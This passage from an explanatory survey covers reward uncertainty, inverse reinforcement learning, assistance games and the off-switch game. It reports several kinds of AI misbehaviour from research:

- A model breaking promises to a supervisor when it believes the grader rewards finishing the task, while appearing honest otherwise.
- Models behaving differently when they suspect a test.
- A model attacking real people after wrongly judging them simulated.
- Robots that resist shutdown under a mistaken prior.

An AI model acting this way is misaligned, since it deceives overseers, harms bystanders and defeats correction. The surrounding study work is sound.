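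The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke this promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

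According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite in each case. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An auditor who saw only those runs might have called it honest. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify official reports.

This is stronger evidence about motive than the toxicity studies offer, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. But the measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. The same problem arose with the Mexican parents who responded identically to a subsidy although they valued school for different reasons.

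The result also comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that it doesn't seek reward or that it didn't absorb the documents. More capable models might also notice that someone has planted a belief.

### When a model suspects a test

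Almost all the evidence about a model's goals comes from tests, and newer models often notice that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these examinations indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

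A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. But suppose, as a worst case, that a model suspects a test in 95% of runs and always behaves well when it does, but has a 5% chance of misbehaving in each of the other runs. Only 50 of 1,000 test runs could then reveal misbehavior, and the chance that none of them would is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

Outsiders know little about how real models' behaviour changes when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. A judging model linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed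 the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

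## Methods that act on an uncertain reward, and how they have been tested

Experiments and field data often leave an engineer with several rewards that fit the same behaviour. Some researchers argue that a program doesn't need to know which reward is right if it accounts for its uncertainty. Optimising a single best guess is risky. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a stand-in reward *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another under the stand-in but lower under the true reward. It argues that a stand-in must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimise, and that rewards from IRL are perhaps better used as aids to learning a policy.

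The square could be a puddle or a cliff edge. The robot that assumed a puddle took the short way because it would lose 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 on the detour. For a robot that gives the cliff edge a 1% probability, the expected loss on the short way is 0.99 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 1,000.2 = 11.2 points, so it takes the detour. The detour becomes the better choice once the probability of a cliff edge exceeds about one in 5,000.

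The robot would do the same if the square had a known penalty of 10.99 points, the average of the two possibilities. In general, for any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[J_R(\pi)\right] = J_{\bar R}(\pi)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the possible rewards. In their 2016 paper on cooperative IRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot which can learn nothing more does best by maximising this average. Such a robot behaves exactly like one with a single fixed reward. Doubt changes its behaviour further only if the robot gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or if it can still learn something before it acts.

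### Sampling rewards

Both approaches need a list of plausible rewards and their probabilities. *Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, produces one by a random walk. The program starts from some reward, changes its weights slightly, and calculates how probable the demonstrations would be under the new weights. It multiplies this by the new reward's prior probability, which is how plausible the reward seemed before the demonstrations. If the result is higher than for the old reward, the program moves to the new one. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new result divided by the old one. Over a long walk, it visits each reward roughly in proportion to the reward's probability given the demonstrations.

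When the demonstrations are uninformative, the outcome depends largely on the prior. Suppose a robot starts 99% sure that the square is a puddle rather than a cliff edge. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 5 takes the detour on about 98% of walks past a puddle and on practically all walks past a cliff edge. Ten detours in a row therefore raise the probability of a cliff edge only from 1% to about 1.2%. If the engineer had left the cliff edge out of the candidates, its probability would have stayed at zero after any number of detours.

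### A bound on what a policy could lose

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used these samples to estimate how badly a policy might do by the expert's standards. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Draw many rewards by Bayesian IRL, scaled so that the absolute values of the weights sum to 1.
2. For each sampled reward $R_i$, compute how much the policy π loses compared with the best policy for that reward: $Z_i = \max_{\pi'} J_{R_i}(\pi') - J_{R_i}(\pi)$.
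3. Sort the losses and report a high percentile.

Suppose ten samples give losses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90. The 90th percentile is the ninth loss, 0.30, about twice the average of 0.154.

Ten samples are too few to trust, because there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten fall below the true 90th percentile. Brown and Niekum therefore go further up the sorted list. For N samples and a percentile α, they get 95% confidence by reporting the loss with rank

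$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + 1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.9, the formula gives the 916th loss instead of the 900th. It treats the samples as independent, but successive rewards in a random walk are similar, so the real confidence can be lower.

They tested the bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with unknown costs for eight kinds of terrain. The expert was optimal, and the policy under test came from Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm. The table shows how much each bound exceeded the real loss on average.

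| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Bounds that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Older bound (Syed and Schapire) | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy could lose more than 20 points in these grids, so the older bound was useless at this scale. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the 95th-percentile bound after one. But the new bound is tight because it relies on a prior and a behavioural model, whereas the older one makes no assumption about which rewards are likely.

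### When the behavioural model is wrong

Brown and Niekum also tested an expert who acted at random 20% of the time. When they assumed a β between 1 and 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than a worst-case bound. When they assumed β = 50, which treats the expert as nearly perfect, the bounds were often lower than the real loss because the program interpreted the expert's mistakes as preferences. Brown and Niekum did not settle how to choose β for a particular person.

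More data can make this worse. The observer who assumed the wrong β inferred a penalty of 360 points for hitting a pedestrian, when the true penalty was 1,000. With thousands of recordings, nearly all the sampled penalties would lie close to 360. The bound on the loss from keeping speed at a corner with a 0.3% risk would then be zero, although the real loss is one point. A high percentile protects against rewards that have a low probability under the program's model, but here the true reward's probability is almost zero.

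### Ranking drivers and game players

The bound can also compare policies from other sources. Brown and Niekum gave the program one 100-step demonstration of safe motorway driving and used the program to rate three simulated drivers. For comparison, they used a worst-case bound equal to the largest difference in any feature total between the policy and the demonstration.

| Policy | Collisions | 95th-percentile bound | Worst-case bound |
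|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranked the safe driver last. The demonstrator had used all the lanes, while the safe driver preferred one, and this difference affected the totals more than the collisions did. The new bound ranked the drivers correctly, although it rated a driver who ignores other cars only slightly worse than the safe one. The program did not have to learn to detect collisions, because one of its features already recorded them.

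Standard Bayesian IRL has to solve a planning problem for every reward it tries, which is too slow for complex tasks. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoided this by ranking the demonstrations and calculating the probability of the ranking instead of the probability of the demonstrations. The probability of a ranking depends only on each demonstration's total reward, so no planning is needed. For Atari games, a neural network summarises each screen in 64 numbers, and the method samples only the weights that turn those numbers into a reward. It drew 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop, while standard Bayesian IRL would have taken more than ten hours to draw one.

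They used the samples to look for policies that exploit the learned reward. The table shows a low percentile of the predicted total reward, and a very negative number is a warning that the policy may be exploiting the learned reward.

| Game and policy | Average predicted reward | 5th percentile | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
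| Breakout, partly trained player | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, trained on the likeliest reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, a player that does nothing survives until the game times out after 99,994 steps. Many sampled rewards give a little for every step, so this player's average looks excellent, but its low percentile is poor. In Breakout, an excellent player had a much worse percentile than one that never releases the ball. None of the demonstrations had scored above 32, so they gave no evidence about whether hitting the higher bricks was good. When the researchers added one ranked recording of each of these two players, the excellent player's percentile rose to 289.1 and the idle player's fell to −13.5.

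In Breakout, the program was too cautious because this kind of play was new to it and its samples disagreed, and more information corrected the mistake. An error in the behavioural model is more dangerous because it can make all the samples agree on a wrong answer.

### Planning cautiously

Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a bound does not tell the program how to find a safer policy. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore put caution into the objective. A percentile is a poor thing to optimise because it ignores how bad the cases beyond it are. In the ten-sample example, a largest loss of 9 instead of 0.90 would leave the 90th percentile at 0.30. They use the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst cases. For the worst two of the ten losses, it would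 rise from 0.60 to 4.65. The program solves

$$\max_\pi \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(\pi,R)\right] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\left[\psi(\pi,R)\right]$$

where ψ is either the policy's total reward or its margin over the expert. At λ = 1 the program considers only the average, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases.

One of the two small tests concerns factory machines with expensive parts. Leaving an old machine alone usually costs little but can cost a great deal. With λ = 1, the program never replaced a part. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate settings slightly lowered the average reward but made the worst cases much better.

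The other test used a grid of white and red squares, where the expert's single path stayed on white. When ψ was the margin over the expert, the most cautious setting avoided red completely, but when ψ was the total reward, it took a short cut through a red square. Some of the sampled rewards penalized white squares heavily and red ones only slightly more, so a long path on white was the worst outcome to guard against. What counts as cautious therefore depends on whether ψ is measured relative to the expert. Brown and colleagues warn that the result may not match a person's idea of safe behaviour and that the method does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous actions and unknown dynamics. Neither version can guard against a reward that the sampling missed.

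### Choosing what to ask

Instead of acting cautiously, a program can ask the expert questions. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) compute a high percentile of the policy's loss for each starting state. Their program asks the expert what to do in the state where this figure is highest, samples new rewards, and repeats until the highest figure falls below a chosen limit.

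An earlier method queried the expert wherever the best action was most uncertain. This wastes queries on choices that hardly matter. In one grid, every route from the right-hand edge crosses a blue square, so knowing how bad blue is would not change the policy there. The earlier method queried the expert about blue twice, while the new one moved on to a yellow square that the policy could avoid.

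In random grids, the new method reduced losses faster than the earlier one. In a harder layout, asking random questions took on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the new method to bring the worst loss close to zero. A different method, which picks the most informative questions, learned more from each answer but took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the new method. The researchers also used simulated answers to teach a program where to put a vase and a spoon on a crowded table, then checked the learned rewards on a real robot.

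A program can also use the bound to decide when to stop asking. This rule has the same weakness as the bound, because a program with the wrong behavioural model can assign high confidence to a wrong reward and stop too early.

### A stated reward as evidence

A hand-written reward can also leave something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat such a reward as evidence about what its designer wants. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass. The reward favours dirt over grass, and she tests it on maps with only those terrains. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never considered.

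The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well where they test them. If w̃ are the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights she really wants and M̃ her test map, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^*\cdot\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

where φ(ξ) are the feature totals of a path ξ that the robot takes when it follows w̃ on M̃, and β says how good a designer Alice is. The test map has no lava, so every possible weight on lava explains her choice equally well. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave on the test map and then runs IRL as if it had watched Alice behave that way β times.

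The robot plans for the worst of the sampled rewards, because averaging them would not protect it. If the weight on lava is as likely to be +10 as −10, the average is zero and the robot would drive straight through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that planning for the worst case needs a reference point against which to measure each reward. Suppose one reward gives route A 3 points and route B 2, and another gives A 0 and B 2. The worst cases are 0 for A and 2 for B, so the robot picks B. Adding 10 points to both routes under the second reward changes nothing about what Alice wants, but the worst cases become 3 and 2, and the robot picks A. In their tests, the best reference point was the robot's typical behaviour on the training map.

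The experiments measured how often the robot touched lava on new maps, where 5% of the squares were lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, the method reliably avoided lava that a robot taking the reward literally crossed. When two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed, the robot headed for a target that both recognised. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used those readings directly. All the methods did worse when her reward relied on a classifier that was trained on dirt, grass and targets and could mistake lava for a target.

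A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold, so the researchers expect that asking the designer will be important. The prior must also include something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants.

The behavioural model here describes the designer's mistakes, and it can be wrong too. Suppose the test map did contain lava, and Alice didn't notice that her robot crossed it. The method would treat her reward as strong evidence that she accepts lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model leaves out systematic mistakes, and they had not yet tested the method with human designers.

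### Averaging over every reward that fits

If an engineer cannot tell which feasible rewards are more plausible, the average over all of them might seem a fair compromise. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) derives this average. Earlier methods either pick any reward that fits, which is too optimistic, or prepare for the worst one, which can be too cautious.

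An average needs weights, and the obvious choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favours some expert policies over others before the program has seen any data. They instead limit how valuable any state can be, and how much better or worse one action can be than another. All the relevant policies then get equal weight in the original environment. After rescaling, the average of the rewards that fit has a simple formula for each behavioural model:

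| Assumed expert | Average reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes a in s, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum causal entropy | $\log \pi(a\mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log \pi(a\mid s)$ minus the log probability of the likeliest action in s |

(For an optimal expert, the formula applies to the states the expert visits.)

The second row is the log-probability reward, which fitted the behaviour at the junction perfectly but failed when the council re-routed the roads. Averaging over all the feasible rewards therefore amounts to copying the actions the expert chooses most often.

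Lazzati and Metelli found the same pattern in simulations. They moved the expert's behaviour to a 10-by-10 grid where every arrow action worked in reverse. The learned policy tended to repeat the actions the expert had used most, much like a policy designed to mimic the expert.

In the original environment, the average reward leads to an optimal policy if the behavioural model is right. If the model is wrong, the program repeats the expert's most common action even where that action is a mistake. Alice, for example, mistakenly put off her paper for eight days out of nine, so the program would put it off too. The method currently works only for problems small enough to list every state. Its result illustrates that uncertainty about the reward is useful only if the program has some information about which errors are likely or serious.

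### Assistance games

Cooperative IRL, also called an *assistance game*, makes learning about the reward part of the task. The person and the robot share a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both benefit when the robot learns about it, so both have a reason to communicate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02 points, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behavior concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person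 gives up 0.02 points in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second. Under the best pair of policies for the person and the robot, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

How a robot should interpret an action therefore depends on whether the person is teaching. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected the person to be and found that regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. The robot learns nothing if it expects random behaviour, but if it expects perfection, it can't distinguish between the many rewards that lead to the same perfect path.

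Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced it by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also removed the requirement that the person be rational, though the engineer still has to supply a model of how the person acts.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues applied assistance games to a much larger problem in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps a person build a structure in a version of the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person wants. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible future actions. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning. In a study with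 human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a structure.

This is good evidence that a program can help real people while uncertain of their goal, even with an imperfect model of them. However, mistakes were easy to undo, since a player could remove a misplaced block, and the true goal belonged to a set that the designers chose. The study measured helpfulness and did not test what happens when the true goal is outside that set.

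*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists assistance games and inverse reward design among the remedies for reward hacking, and says that assistance games can remove incentives for deception. An assistant trained to get high ratings gains by making bad work look good. In an assistance game, the assistant treats a rating only as evidence about what the person wants, so it gains nothing from a misleading one.

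### Why doubt favours the off-switch, and when it stops

Russell's argument that doubt gives a robot a reason to leave its off-switch alone has a precise form. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that is unsure of the value U of something it plans to do. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Going ahead is worth 𝔼[U] and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows U and decides well allows the action only when U is positive, so

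$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(U,0)\right] \ge \max\left(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\right)$$

and letting the person decide is never worse. Suppose the robot gives a 90% probability to the plan being worth 10 points and a 10% probability to it being worth −50. Going ahead is worth 9 − 5 = 4 points on average, and letting the person decide is worth 9.

People make mistakes, which weakens the argument. If the person decides correctly 90% of the time, letting them decide is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 5 = 7.6 points, still more than 4. But if the robot becomes surer that the plan is good, and its probability for the −50 falls below about 2.2%, the expected harm from the person's mistakes exceeds the harm their corrections would prevent, so the robot goes ahead without letting them decide.

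That is reasonable if the robot's probabilities are right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed examples where these probabilities are wrong because the programmers made an error in the prior or in the family of possible rewards. For instance, suppose the plan is really worth −50, but the robot's prior allows only values of 4 and 10. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot can conclude that 4 is more likely than 10, or that the person has made a mistake. Neither conclusion makes stopping worthwhile. More evidence can't correct the robot, because Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero.

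A wrong behavioural model can have the same effect even when the prior is reasonable. As the robot becomes more confident in a wrong reward, it expects to gain less from being corrected, even though the person still has good reason to stop it.

Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified part of the program working correctly, instead of on the whole prior and reward family. An ordinary off-switch that bypasses the robot's calculations is closer to this, but a robot that expects to lose points by stopping still has a reason to interfere with the switch.

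### Imitators that ask for help

A method can also be uncertain about the expert's policy, without having to explain the expert's behaviour by a reward. DAgger relies on an expert to label the states the imitator reaches, and Brown and colleagues mention extensions that return control to the expert where the imitator is likely to act very differently from the expert. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda give a guarantee for a setting where the environment never resets, so a bad mistake could be permanent.

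Their imitator keeps a set of candidate policies that remain plausible given the expert's actions so far. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any candidate gives that action, and with the remaining probability it asks the expert to act. Suppose one candidate brakes with probability 90% and another with probability 60%, and both otherwise keep speed. The imitator then brakes with probability 60%, keeps speed with probability 10%, and asks the expert with probability 30%.

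If the true expert's policy π_E is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert would. When the imitator asks, the expert acts as usual. With θ as the probability of asking, the total probability of an action a is therefore

$$P(a) \le \pi_E(a) + \theta\,\pi_E(a) = (1+\theta)\,\pi_E(a)$$

An action that the expert would never take keeps a probability of zero. An imitator that averaged the two candidates could take such an action if the wrong candidate allowed it.

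The factors multiply over many steps. If the imitator asks the expert 10% of the time for 100 steps, a given course of events can be up to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely under the imitator as under the expert. If it asks 1% of the time, the limit is only 2.7 times. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that asking becomes rare over time, and that an event sufficiently unlikely under the expert remains unlikely under the imitator. As in the safety case for copying, nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance.

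The imitator needs an expert who is available, especially at the start, and who can answer in time. A driver, for example, can't take over halfway round a blind corner. To keep the true expert in the set with high probability, the imitator must also keep candidates that look very unlikely, and these make it query the expert more often. No computer could consider every policy that might describe a person, so a practical version has to use a smaller set.

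This method makes no assumption about how a reward produces actions, so it can't misread an expert's error as a preference, though it will copy the error. It can still be confidently wrong if no candidate describes the expert. If the expert is the driver who brakes on hearing a child behind a wall, and the imitator receives only images, its candidates will converge on predicting that the driver brakes at random. The imitator will then stop querying the expert, even though it still fails to brake for most of the children.
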